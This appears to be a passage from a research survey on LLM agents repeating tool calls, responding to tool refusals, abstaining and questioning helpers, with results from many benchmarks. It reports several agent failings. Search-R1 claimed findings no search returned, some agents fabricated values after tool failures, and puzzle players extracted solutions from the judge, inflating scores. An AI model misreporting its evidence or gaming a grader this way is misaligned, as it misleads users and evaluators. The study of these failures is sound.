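A model that repeats itself more isn't always weaker. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 3.40 detections of fixation per 100 steps and Qwen3.6-27B had 1.82, but DeepSeek fixed slightly more bugs unaided, 38 compared with 35.

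### Imitating earlier turns

One proposed cause of repetition is that the model copies itself. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, call this *conversational inertia* and explain it by the way language models use examples:

1. A model that reads several worked examples in its prompt tends to answer the next question in the same form. This is usually helpful and is known as few-shot learning.
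2. In an agent's record, the model's own earlier turns look like such examples, since each consists of a situation followed by a reply.
3. The model therefore draws on its earlier replies as well as on the latest result. If many of those replies contain a failed action, another action of the same kind becomes more likely.
4. The new action joins the record, where it serves as one more example.

To look for this copying, Wan and colleagues measured *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model writes the next one. If a model is copying an earlier reply, it should give extra weight to tokens around the tenth position of that reply when it writes the tenth token of the new one. These weights form a diagonal line when plotted as a grid. The researchers averaged the weights in the model's final layer and added up those within about five tokens of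 the matching position.

Diagonal attention was strong even when the replies varied. As the record grew, the model gave increasing weight to its own earlier replies, while the weight on messages containing the environment's results stayed about the same. The growing amount of text alone does not explain the increase, because the number of results was growing too.

If earlier turns encourage copying, deleting some of them should help. Wan and colleagues tested this in eight environments, including a maze, an online shop and the puzzle game 2048. One version of the agent kept its full history and another kept only the last six turns. A third let the history grow to twelve turns, cut it back to the latest one, and let it grow again. The average scores were as follows:

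| Model | Full history | Last six turns | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

In the maze, clearing the history raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.0 to 83.0. Adding summaries of the deleted turns barely changed its average, so the benefit seems to come from the deletion. But some tasks depend on older information. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history. On BrowseComp, periodically clearing the entire history did no better than keeping only the last six turns (both scored 25.0%), while cutting the history to six turns once it reached twelve scored 29.3%.

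Wan and colleagues also trained models to resist copying. At each step of a practice run, the model proposed one action after reading the full history and another after reading only the recent turns. The program carried out the full-history action, so the practice runs included the poor situations that copying leads to. Training then made the model, when given only the short history, more likely to choose the short-history action and less likely to choose the full-history action. No one has to judge which action was better, because the method assumes the short-history action is less affected by copying.

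The training reduced Qwen3-8B's diagonal attention by 14.5% with a full history and by about 11% with shorter ones. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with a full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose only from 59.2 to 59.8 with clearing and fell slightly with a full history.

These results show that a long history can hurt an agent, but they are weaker evidence of copying. Attention weights and scores don't measure how often an agent repeats an action, and a shorter history could also raise scores by removing misleading results and making the remaining text easier to use. The best evidence for copying is that training reduced diagonal attention by about 10% more than attention to earlier replies in general. If the model had only learned to rely less on its history, both should have fallen by similar amounts.

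Imitation could also help explain why plan-first agents repeat themselves less, since they write fewer turns they could imitate. It doesn't explain why GPT-4.1-mini rarely repeated a call even when it worked step by step.

How the program selects each token also affects repetition. Wan and colleagues allowed some randomness because always choosing the most likely token can trap an agent in a loop. Yang and colleagues allowed none, so their agents may have been unusually prone to exact repetition.

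### Relying on outdated information

An agent may also repeat a call because it still relies on something that later results have contradicted. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) call this *belief inertia* in *ScrambleToolBench* and built a test in which information about the tools goes out of date. The agent gets 28 tools with meaningless names, such as "fn_32e7", and has to learn what they do by trying them. It then works through five tasks. In one version, seven of the names switch to different tools between tasks without warning.

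Toh and colleagues counted *stale calls*, in which the agent calls a tool by a name that no longer runs it. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.75, Claude Sonnet 5 2.33 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93.

A stale call is not necessarily a mistake, because the agent has to use an old name at least once to discover that it has changed. Old names can also lead to the right tool. Suppose that A used to read files, B listed programs and C tested the network, but now A tests the network, B reads files and C lists programs. An agent that wants to read a file calls A and gets a network test. It sees in its notes that C used to test the network, so it calls C and gets the program list. B used to list programs, so it calls B and finds the file reader.

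Toh and colleagues call this *cycle tracing*. In their test, an agent with complete notes needs at most six extra calls to do it, and averages 4.25 per task because some tasks do not need a tool that has moved. Trying the other names at random would take about 14 extra calls to find one missing tool.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 did not consistently use this shortcut. In successful runs, each change of names added about 18 actions for Gemini and 19 for Claude, partly because their notes were incomplete. By the end of the first task, Gemini had successfully used only about 21 of the 28 tools, and Claude about 22. Much of the extra effort therefore went into searching rather than repeating an old call.

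Stale calls also did not indicate a weak model. Sonnet 5 completed all 20 of its runs with changing names, while GPT-5.4 Mini made almost no stale calls and solved no tasks. An agent that learns little and gives up early makes few stale calls because it has little outdated information to use.

In another version of the test, 15% of valid calls timed out at random, and the right response to a timeout was to repeat the call. Sonnet 5 immediately repeated 71.8% of its timed-out calls. GPT-OSS 20B never repeated one immediately and later returned to only 21.4% of its timed-out calls. Counting identical calls would make Sonnet 5 look worse because it handled these failures correctly.

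Keeping written notes on the tools reduced Qwen's stale calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task but increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, perhaps because Claude's notes preserved outdated entries.

### Failures the agent never sees

The agents that Stojanovska and colleagues tested sometimes repeated a request because they had no information about why it had failed. An agent that uses sub-agents receives only their final answers, so it can miss errors that it would see if it searched for itself, such as a page that would not open. In one case, a sub-agent could not open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated visitors, and it did not report the problem. The main agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

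When a site blocked a page, agents that searched directly still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 52% to 54% for those that used sub-agents. Missing information cannot fully explain the repeated requests, because main agents also delegated the same task again after 6.4% to 8.8% of correct answers, although some of these repeats may have been checks. Instructing sub-agents to report failures and forbidding equivalent queries brought only limited gains.

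## What agents do when the tool refuses

Agents respond very differently even to an explicit refusal from a tool. Some stop and say that they do not know, while others keep calling the tool or answer from memory. Refusals therefore raise the call counts of only some agents, and the extra calls often come in runs that would have failed anyway.

### What a refusal can mean

A refusal can mean that the information is not there, that the request is outside the tool's scope, or that the tool is broken. Suppose an agent needs to know the year in which a certain bridge opened:

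- A library catalogue replies that it has no entry for the bridge. The agent should check its query for mistakes, such as a misspelled name, and then try another source. If there is no other source, it should abstain.
- A map service replies that it gives only locations and distances. No rewording will get the year out of it, so the agent should use another tool. It could still ask the map service for the name of the nearest town if that would help with the next search.
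- The catalogue replies that it is temporarily unavailable. The same query may work a moment later, so one or two identical retries are reasonable. If they fail, the agent should look for a substitute or report the fault. It has learned nothing about whether the catalogue covers the bridge.

A tool may also refuse because the agent lacks permission, and the agent should then leave the matter to whoever can grant it.

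Many replies, such as a bare "no result", could come from any of these tools. An agent that mistakes a broken tool for an empty one gives up too early, and one that mistakes an empty tool for a broken one repeats a call that won't succeed. In all three cases, the agent may already know the answer, and can give it if it says it is relying on memory.

### A search tool that can refuse

Chandradevan and colleagues built a search tool that can refuse, and tested how agents respond when the information is missing. They used 21 million Wikipedia passages, 257 questions that people had typed into Google, taken from Natural Questions, and 300 questions from HotpotQA. Each agent attempted every question twice, once with the full index and once with the answer removed. To remove an answer, the researchers filtered out all passages from the relevant articles, about 30 per question, and any other passage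 that contained the answer. They later checked all 266,969 passages that agents had seen in this condition, and none contained the answer, so a right answer could only have come from memory.

When the answer was missing, the tool returned one of five messages:

1. the code "NULL_RESULT"
2. an empty list of results
3. the code, the sentence "No reliable results were found for this query", and a remark that the index might lack the information
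4. the third message plus a suggestion to try a different query, or to answer "unknown" if the search results could not settle the question
5. the usual irrelevant passages, with a warning that they might be irrelevant

The fifth message is a warning rather than a refusal. The tool's description did not mention any of these replies. In most cases, the agents' instructions allowed them eight searches and let them answer "unknown". Search-R1, a small model trained to search, kept its own instructions.

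The table compares the ordinary tool, which returned irrelevant passages, with the tool that gave the third message. All figures are for questions whose answers were missing.

| Agent | Natural Questions: abstained | Natural Questions: searches | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2%, 90.7% | 1.2, 1.2 | 12.3%, 97.3% | 1.4, 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4%, 99.6% | 1.0, 1.0 | 41.3%, 100% | 1.1, 1.1 |
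| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6%, 34.2% | 4.1, 4.1 | 40.7%, 80.3% | 6.4, 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8%, 1.6% | 2.2, 4.3 | 2.3%, 4.0% | 4.1, 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4%, 2.7% | 2.3, 2.3 | 2.0%, 4.7% | 3.3, 3.1 |
| Search-R1 | 0.0%, 0.8% | 2.9, 4.6 | 0.0%, 0.7% | 3.5, 5.2 |

The seventh agent, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, behaved like its successor and abstained on only 7.4% of Natural Questions after refusals.

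The two Qwen models nearly always abstained when the tool refused. Haiku abstained on most HotpotQA questions but on only a third of those from Natural Questions. The other agents rarely abstained, although about a quarter of Sonnet 5.5's runs ended without any answer.

Refusals led to more searches for Search-R1 and Sonnet 5.5 on both sets of questions, and for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA. The extra searches did not make the agent much less accurate in any of these cases. Search-R1 was wrong 94.2% of the time on Natural Questions when it received irrelevant passages and 92.6% when it received refusals. Qwen3-8B's extra searches usually ended in an abstention, which is the best response here but scores 0 under the simplest grading rule. Both agents would therefore add long, unsuccessful runs to a correlation between tool calls and accuracy.

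Search-R1's training may explain why it never gave up. Its developers rewarded only correct final answers, so answering "unknown" never earned a reward. In 72% of its wrong runs after refusals, its reasoning also reported a finding that no search had returned. After four refusals in a row, for example, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true of the Laertes in *Hamlet*, but it came from the model's memory rather than a search.

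### When answering anyway is reasonable

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also ignored the refusals, with better results. Across the two sets of questions, they answered correctly from memory 39% of the time and incorrectly about 43%.

Whether they should have abstained depends on the cost of a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention or a missing answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, their average score was

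0.39 − 0.43k.

This is positive as long as k is below about 0.9. Under a rule that scores wrong answers and abstentions the same, answering was clearly better. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, these agents would have done slightly better by always abstaining, and better still by abstaining only when their memory was doubtful. The true break-even point is probably somewhat higher, because the automatic grader rejected some right answers.

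Chandradevan and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent reads before the task. The sentence told the agent to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the search results did not support an answer. With this sentence and the ordinary tool, Opus 5.5 abstained on 21.4% of Natural Questions instead of 0.4%. But its right answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%, so it mostly withheld answers it knew. It also searched 4.0 times per question instead of 2.3, presumably to find support for those answers. Under the same instruction, Sonnet 5.5's wrong answers fell by more than its right ones.

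### Wording and placement

The next table gives the average abstention rate of the three agents that responded to refusals (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku) over both sets of questions.

| What the tool returned | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant passages with a warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code alone | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
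| The code, the explanation and the suggestion | 92.5% |

Most of the increase comes from leaving out the passages. An empty list worked as well as the code, even though it gives the agent no explanation, while keeping the passages and adding a plain warning above them hardly helped. With the ordinary tool, 65% of the wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage, so agents tend to use such passages when they see them.

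The suggestion in the fourth message affected Haiku most, whose abstention rate on Natural Questions rose from 34.2% to 69.6%. Haiku's instructions already allowed it to answer "unknown" if it could not answer. The suggestion extended this to any question the search results could not settle, which may have led Haiku to stop relying on memory. The same message cut Qwen3-8B's searches on HotpotQA from 4.1 to 1.7, even though it also suggested trying another query.

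Chandradevan and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the tool's reply for Qwen and Haiku, and in the system prompt for the 5.5 models. The evidence is mixed. Once the tool refused, placement made little difference for Qwen3-8B, which abstained on 94.9% of Natural Questions when the instruction was in the tool's reply and 95.3% when it was in the system prompt. Saying in the tool's description that it might refuse also changed little.

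Opus 5.5 responded more to the system prompt (21.4%) than to the suggestion in the tool's reply (5.4%). However, the system prompt was also worded more strongly. It stated that the agent *must* answer "unknown", while the reply only suggested considering it. Developers also train models to be wary of instructions inside tool results, because outsiders can plant them there, and this may also have contributed to the difference.

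### When the refusal is wrong

In these tests the tool refused only when the answer was missing, so its refusals could not make the agents miss any right answers. A real search engine has to estimate whether its search has failed, and will sometimes refuse even though the answer is there.

Let h be the share of questions whose answers are missing, r the chance that the tool refuses on such a question, and f the chance that it refuses on a question it could have answered. After a refusal, the probability that the answer is missing is

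hr / [hr + (1 − h)f].

The most sensitive detector that Chandradevan and colleagues tried was another language model, which checked the passages and discarded those it judged useless. With Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, it produced at least one refusal on 61% of the questions with missing answers and on 28% of the others. If half the questions have missing answers, about 69% of the questions that get a refusal will be among them. If only one in ten has a missing answer, that share falls to 19%, and an agent that gives up at the first refusal will usually be wrong to do so.

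With the same detector, Haiku's accuracy on HotpotQA questions that the tool could have answered fell from 54.0% to 45.3%, because the tool wrongly refused on 52% of them. A simpler detector, based on how well the passages matched the query, made far fewer false refusals. But when Qwen3-8B was searching, it refused on only 16% of the Natural Questions items with missing answers.

A second search with different wording is therefore often justified after a refusal. Agents could better decide whether to search again if the tool also reported how often its refusals are right.

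### Failures without a refusal

Irrelevant results can serve an agent much as a refusal does, if it acts on them. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned paragraphs belonging to other questions. After each result, they asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The agents whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions, while the other two did so more often.

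On 284 questions, Haiku rated five results in a row useless, but it stopped and answered at that point on only one. When the researchers made it answer there, it got 114 right. It usually kept searching for better evidence until it ran out of steps without answering, so it missed questions it could have answered from memory.

At first the prompt did not mention the eight-step limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, which could explain some of this behavior. When Zhang and colleagues stated both, the smaller models did answer, but mostly at the last step. When the limit was doubled, these models waited until the new last step to answer and made about twice as many calls to a failing tool, with no gain in accuracy. A written rule to answer after five useless results had at most a partial effect. To get every model to follow the rule, the program had to remove every option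 except answering.

In the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, Haiku also searched equally often whether the tool refused or returned irrelevant passages. The refusals changed its final answer but not when it stopped searching.

Other kinds of tools produce the same problem. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested agents in 16 domains with tools that returned nothing usable. The agents had no other way to get the value they needed, and some made one up. Fabrication depended more on whether the tool signalled its failure than on the surrounding program's prompt, although an added instruction could also cut dishonest replies by roughly a factor of ten.

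### Missing tools and broken tools

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognize tasks they should not complete. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is feasible, and the other differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to go ahead. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first task and abstains from the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

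Two of the eight categories concern tools. In one, the available tools cannot do the job, for example because they can read the file format the user wants but not write it. The agent can see this before making any call. In the other, a necessary tool keeps returning errors. A tool counts as necessary only if nothing else can replace it. If the email-forwarding function is broken but the agent can still read the message and send new ones, it should send the message as a new email.

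On average, the 17 models passed 67% of the pairs with insufficient tools and about 56% of those with a broken tool. The two abilities do not always go together. The next table shows how often a model that completed the feasible task in a pair also abstained correctly.

| Model | Insufficient tools | Broken tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 96% |
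| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 31% |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried them once, so the smaller differences mean little. The gaps for the last three models are large enough to suggest that noticing a missing tool and responding to a failing one are different skills.

Here, an agent that should abstain passes the task only if it stops and says so. Xie and colleagues similarly do not count a search agent as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty but keeps searching. Across all eight categories, agents abstained properly in 59.9% of the tasks where they should have. In another 17.8% they held back without explaining why, and in 2.6% they carried out the action and then reported that they had not.

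In 74% of failures where the problem appeared partway through a task, the agent had already received a tool result that revealed the problem but continued anyway. Failing to notice the problem was therefore usually not the cause.

*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) measures how many steps an agent takes after the problem appears, which Liu and colleagues did not measure. According to Liu and colleagues, Luo, Wen and Wang adapted an online shop, a set of command-line tasks and a collection of unanswerable questions so that some tasks became impossible. In some of these the request itself is flawed, while in others the agent has to explore before it can find out, for instance, that the shop does not stock the item. Chandradevan and colleagues summarize the result as showing that agents rarely stop when there is no answer to find. However, the test uses a fixed search budget, and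 Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that an agent may stop when its budget is nearly gone without having recognized that the task is impossible.

### Finding another route

When a tool is broken but a substitute exists, an agent should make more calls. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions that agents had to search. Each question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The researchers disabled the first suitable function an agent tried, and the agent received a message that the function was unavailable and that it should try another.

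| Model | Accuracy without failures | Accuracy with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the reasons for their failures are more informative. In 53% to 66% of failed runs, the agent's searches never found the function it needed. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 just the necessary functions, disabling one lowered its accuracy only slightly. Qwen could evidently change its plan after a refusal, but it had trouble finding the alternative in a large library.

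When only useless functions were available, Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 tended to continue until it ran out of turns. On solvable questions, correct runs took fewer turns than incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that extra turns do not help, but the same pattern would appear if agents simply stopped once they succeeded.

A model may keep calling a failing tool even when it has a working alternative. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a second search tool that always worked, and the prompt suggested using it when the first was not useful. When the first tool failed throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched after one useless result. Llama 3.1 8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action. Its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the first tool worked, because it kept calling the failing tool when the other one would have helped.

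### A simulated patient that declines to answer

Researchers noticed agents repeating questions after refusals as early as 2024. In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had a model play a doctor who knows only a patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, the doctor could ask the simulated patient a question or choose a diagnosis or treatment from a list. If the patient's record did not contain the answer, the patient was to reply, "The patient cannot answer this question, please do not ask this question again."

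The doctor models were also instructed not to repeat themselves, but they often did, especially when the record did not contain the answer. Giving them the option to ask questions lowered their accuracy by 11.3% on average, compared with answering from the initial information alone. For GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 42.2%.

Li and colleagues then edited GPT-3.5's conversations before it made its final choice. Removing the questions the patient could not answer raised accuracy by about two percentage points, and so did removing the repeated questions. Removing both did not raise it further, probably because they were largely the same questions. When the researchers removed the repeats and also rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, accuracy rose to about 47.9%, higher than without any questions.

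The doctor had asked its questions before the record was edited, so differences in difficulty or in when it stopped cannot explain the gains. Refused and repeated questions may therefore do some harm just by remaining in the record. The two-point gains are uncertain because each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. But the models asked no questions in most cases, so the effect on the conversations that contained refusals could have been considerably larger.

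## Asking a helper for the answer instead of for information

A helper can have every fact a task needs and still be unable, or forbidden, to solve it. An agent that asks such a helper for the answer gets a refusal or a poor guess, when it could have asked for the separate facts and worked out the answer itself. Some agents keep asking for the answer, or for agreement with an answer they have already chosen. This habit may not explain why long runs fail, because in the closest available comparisons the models that ask more questions tend to do better.

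### How much a question rules out

In this invented game, a helper has picked one of 16 equally likely animals and answers only yes or no. If eight of the animals live in water, the question "Does it live in water?" leaves eight possibilities whatever the reply. The guess "Is it the penguin?" is right one time in 16 and otherwise leaves 15 possibilities. When the reply would be yes for m of n equally likely possibilities, the expected number left is

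[m² + (n − m)²] / n.

This gives 8 for the question about water and 14.1 for the guess. The request "Tell me which animal it is" leaves all 16, because the helper would refuse in the same words whatever the animal was.

Now suppose that agents may ask up to five questions before naming an animal. One agent halves the possibilities each time, so it needs four questions and is always right. Another asks about one animal at a time and stops if the helper says yes. It averages 4.4 questions and names the right animal in 37.5% of games, so it makes more calls and is right less often, even though each "no" rules out an animal. An agent that asks the helper for the answer five times and then guesses is right in about 6% of games.

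Guessing is not always a poor choice. When two animals remain, naming one of them rules out as much as any other question could.

Splitting the task also helps when the helper answers but reasons badly, provided the agent can identify which facts matter. A vision model may read a clock and a departure board correctly but fail to compare them.

### A helper that accepts only questions about what is visible

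The helper in the bus example follows the design of VISTA, the system in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*. Ye and colleagues built VISTA because vision models often answer from misleading surroundings. One vision model was asked whether some men were assembling parts of a building and answered yes, apparently because of the scaffolding and the men's clothes. VISTA's text-only agent asked what the men were doing and correctly answered no.

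The agent was trained by reinforcement learning on 641 questions, with a reward only for correct final answers. Another test had the helper answer every query instead of refusing some. SpuriVerse contains pictures with misleading surroundings, while SeedBench contains ordinary scenes.

| Agent and helper | SpuriVerse: accuracy | Rounds | Refused | SeedBench: accuracy | Rounds | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
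| Untrained, helper refuses | 46.3% | 3.4 | 18% | 68.9% | 3.4 | 20% |
| Untrained, helper answers everything | 43.2% | 3.1 | 0% | 71.0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Trained, helper refuses | 53.8% | 7.3 | 32% | 76.4% | 6.6 | 29% |
| Trained, helper answers everything | 51.4% | 6.0 | 0% | 77.3% | 5.4 | 0% |

Training roughly doubled the length of the conversations and increased the share of refused queries, but accuracy still rose. Frequent refusals therefore do not always mean that an agent is weak. Some of the extra queries may still have been unnecessary, since the reward did not penalize them.

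The refusals raised accuracy by two to three percentage points on the misleading pictures and lowered it by one to two points on the ordinary ones. These differences are small but make sense, because the vision model tends to judge by the surroundings when it answers directly, which usually helps on ordinary pictures and hurts on misleading ones.

A helper can also be useful without any such rule. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired a small vision model with a text-only version of GPT-4. The vision model saw the question, described the picture in detail and wrote the final answer after the discussion. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the vision model scored 54.0% alone and 64.6% with GPT-4. A single exchange gave 64.0%, and across four benchmarks later exchanges added only 0.6 to 1.8 points.

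### A helper that is often wrong

Nguyen and colleagues cite VISTA as an example of "blind" visual question answering, in which the reasoning model does not receive the image. Their own benchmark, VisualNoiseQA, has the same setup, but its vision model attempts every question and is often wrong. The benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, charts, and subjects that require outside knowledge, such as landmarks.

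The researchers chose questions that the vision model usually gets wrong, then kept only those that a person who could not see the picture had solved by questioning the vision model. This second filter ensured that the vision model could give a careful questioner enough information to answer correctly.

The table gives accuracy with InternVL3.5-8B as the vision model. The prompt told agents to keep a running probability for each option and answer only when at least 90% confident.

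| Who answered | Everyday scenes | Charts | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model, given the original question | 27.0% | 35.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.0% | 34.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48.6% | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| People | 72.0% | 86.0% | 69.3% |

Qwen3.5-122B beat the vision model by 22 to 36 points, though it received no images. Qwen2.5-7B did not improve on charts. The people in the last row were different from those who solved the same questions during filtering, but the filter still favored human methods of questioning. The people in the last row could also look up background knowledge for the third group of questions.

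More queries helped on some questions but not others. With the standard ReAct prompt, Qwen3.5-122B made about 1.5 queries per question on charts and everyday scenes. The prompt with running probabilities raised this to between three and four. Accuracy on charts rose by 14 to 16 points, depending on the vision model, but on everyday scenes it rose by 2.6 points with one vision model and fell by 2.8 with the other. A third prompt had agents estimate how informative each possible query would be before choosing one. It produced as many as 9.8 queries per question and usually had the lowest accuracy of the three. The prompts differ in more than the number of queries, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of asking more.

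### Deciding early and asking for agreement

Nguyen and colleagues replayed 2,000 conversations to find out when agents settled on an answer. After each reply, they had the same model estimate the probability that its reasoning so far had implied for each option.

For Qwen3.5-122B, the average probability of the correct option rose steadily, reaching 0.44 on everyday scenes and 0.57 on questions about landmarks and other cultural knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose only from 0.25 to about 0.32. But after the first reply, the smaller model was already more than 70% confident in some option in 46% of its conversations about everyday scenes, compared with 13% for the larger model. The smaller model was also slightly more confident in its wrong answers (0.93) than in its right ones (0.89).

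These probabilities are the models' own later accounts, and a model told to wait for 90% confidence may simply report 90% when it answers. The early jump in confidence is harder to explain in this way, and it fits what the smaller model asked. An automatic judge sorted 1,937 queries by type:

| Who asked | First query: broad description | First query: specific detail | Later queries: confirmation |
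|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75% | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 57% | 23% |

A *confirmatory query* asks the helper to agree with a claim, as in "So the answer is (B), correct?" That example is also a direct-answer query, but a request to confirm one detail is not. The benchmark's comparative queries, which ask the helper which option fits best, also include direct-answer queries. The shares in the table therefore measure a related habit, not direct-answer queries. The judge also made some errors, so the difference between 13% and 15% means little.

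Agreement is weak evidence if the helper tends to agree. If it says yes to 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones, a yes raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to only 56%. An open question doesn't suggest a reply, so the helper has less chance to go along with the agent.

In one everyday scene, a human questioner handled doubtful replies better than both Qwen models. The question was whether a woman's boots overlapped her jeans, the jeans overlapped the boots, or the two lay side by side. The human first got the reply that the jeans were over the boots and then, with all five samples agreeing, that the boots were over the jeans. The human stopped asking about overlap and asked what was near each item. The replies mentioned a handbag, a beret and a sweater, which suggested that the clothes were laid out side by side, and this was correct. Both Qwen models noticed contradictions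 in the replies, but each settled on one of the two overlaps.

The person asked eight questions in that case, and the models asked three and four. Overall, Qwen3.5-122B also made more of the classified queries than Qwen2.5-7B (848 vs. 602). Deciding early shortens a run, so the weaker model's habits would tend to make the correlation between calls and accuracy positive in this benchmark.

### Fourteen questions about one point

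Agents can also fail by guessing instead of narrowing down the possibilities. *Evaluation Hallucination in Multi-Round Incomplete Information Lateral-Driven Reasoning Tasks* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 176 situation puzzles, in which a player hears a strange story and must work out what happened by questioning a judge who knows the solution. GPT-4o acted as the judge, and a game could last up to 50 rounds.

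In one game, the player asked 14 questions in a row about who had taken a daughter away. It asked whether her father had taken her, then her mother, then her sister, and the judge kept saying no. Each reply ruled out only one person. Asking "Was it a member of her family?" would have replaced several of these questions, and asking why someone took her might have replaced more.

This is strategic fixation with a helper that answers every question. It can produce a long, unsuccessful run, but Dong and colleagues do not report how often it happened or how it affected accuracy. They say people usually change the subject after a few attempts, but give no results from human players.

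They do count a more direct shortcut, which is asking the judge for the answer. In one puzzle, a player who had to explain why a grandmother forbade apples of a certain color admitted defeat and asked the judge for the truth. The judge was not supposed to reveal the solution but did, then congratulated the player for repeating it.

Across the 11 models, players got the solution from the judge in 36 of the 368 games marked correct, about 10%. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-Plus never did, while Llama 3.1 70B did in 7 of its 39. The count excludes requests the judge refused, so it doesn't show how often such requests succeed. In these games, asking for the answer raised the measured accuracy because the judge was both the helper and the grader.

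### When the answer is not among the permitted questions

A benchmark can avoid this kind of leak by making it impossible to request the answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents *MT-InfoSeek*, a benchmark in which an agent has to find the value of a target. In four of the five subject areas, the agent may ask for any unknown fact on a list that excludes the target.

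For each problem, k is the smallest number of facts that is certain to identify the target. In one example, an animal that can swim may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Learning that it has gills would be enough to identify it as a shark. But to be sure of identifying any of the four, the agent needs to know whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers, so k is 3.

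The replies come from one of three kinds of oracle:

- The *adversarial* oracle gives a reply that fits the rules of the problem but leaves as many answers open as possible.
- The *random* oracle picks any reply that fits, and may say that it is not sure.
- The *cooperative* oracle gives the reply, consistent with the true answer, that narrows the possibilities most.

If an agent first asks about gills, the adversarial oracle will say no, which leaves three animals. An agent using the same questions can therefore need more calls with one oracle than with another, so the number of calls depends partly on the helper. Huang and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold for all three oracles.

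*Final sufficiency* measures whether the facts a model has collected leave only one possible answer. This makes it possible to assess how well the model asks questions separately from how well it reasons about the replies. In the logic problems, models seldom predicted that nothing was missing, but they tended to underestimate how many facts they still needed. When two facts were missing, they predicted too few about four times as often as too many. Many then stopped asking before they had enough.

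Models that took more turns tended to have higher final sufficiency. On the logic problems, Pearson's r across models rose from 0.19 when one fact was missing to 0.66 when three were. On gene regulation problems with four missing facts, it was 0.77 in one version and 0.97 in another. If the logic result covers the same 14 models as a related test, the 95% confidence interval for 0.66 is about 0.20 to 0.88.

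Part of this relationship follows from how sufficiency is measured. Another fact can never make the collected facts less sufficient, so the score cannot fall as a conversation continues. The agent's accuracy can fall, because it can become confused by what it has read.

The fifth area is the game of 20 questions, in which agents write their own questions. Here Huang and colleagues measure informativeness by *expected information gain*:

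gain = H(before) − expected H(after), where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The sum runs over the possible targets, and p is the probability of each. For the 16 animals, H is 4 bits. A question that rules out half of them gains 1 bit, and a guess at one animal gains about 0.34 bits. A refusal gains nothing if the helper would have refused whichever animal was the target. Models that asked more informative questions generally found the target more often. But good questions were not enough, because when different models read the same finished conversation, some identified the target much more reliably than others.

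### Penalizing both too many and too few questions

Counting an agent's calls doesn't distinguish useful questions from useless ones. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, propose a score that does. They removed or obscured three to five essential details, which they call *blockers*, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, an agent might have to count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick stop is.

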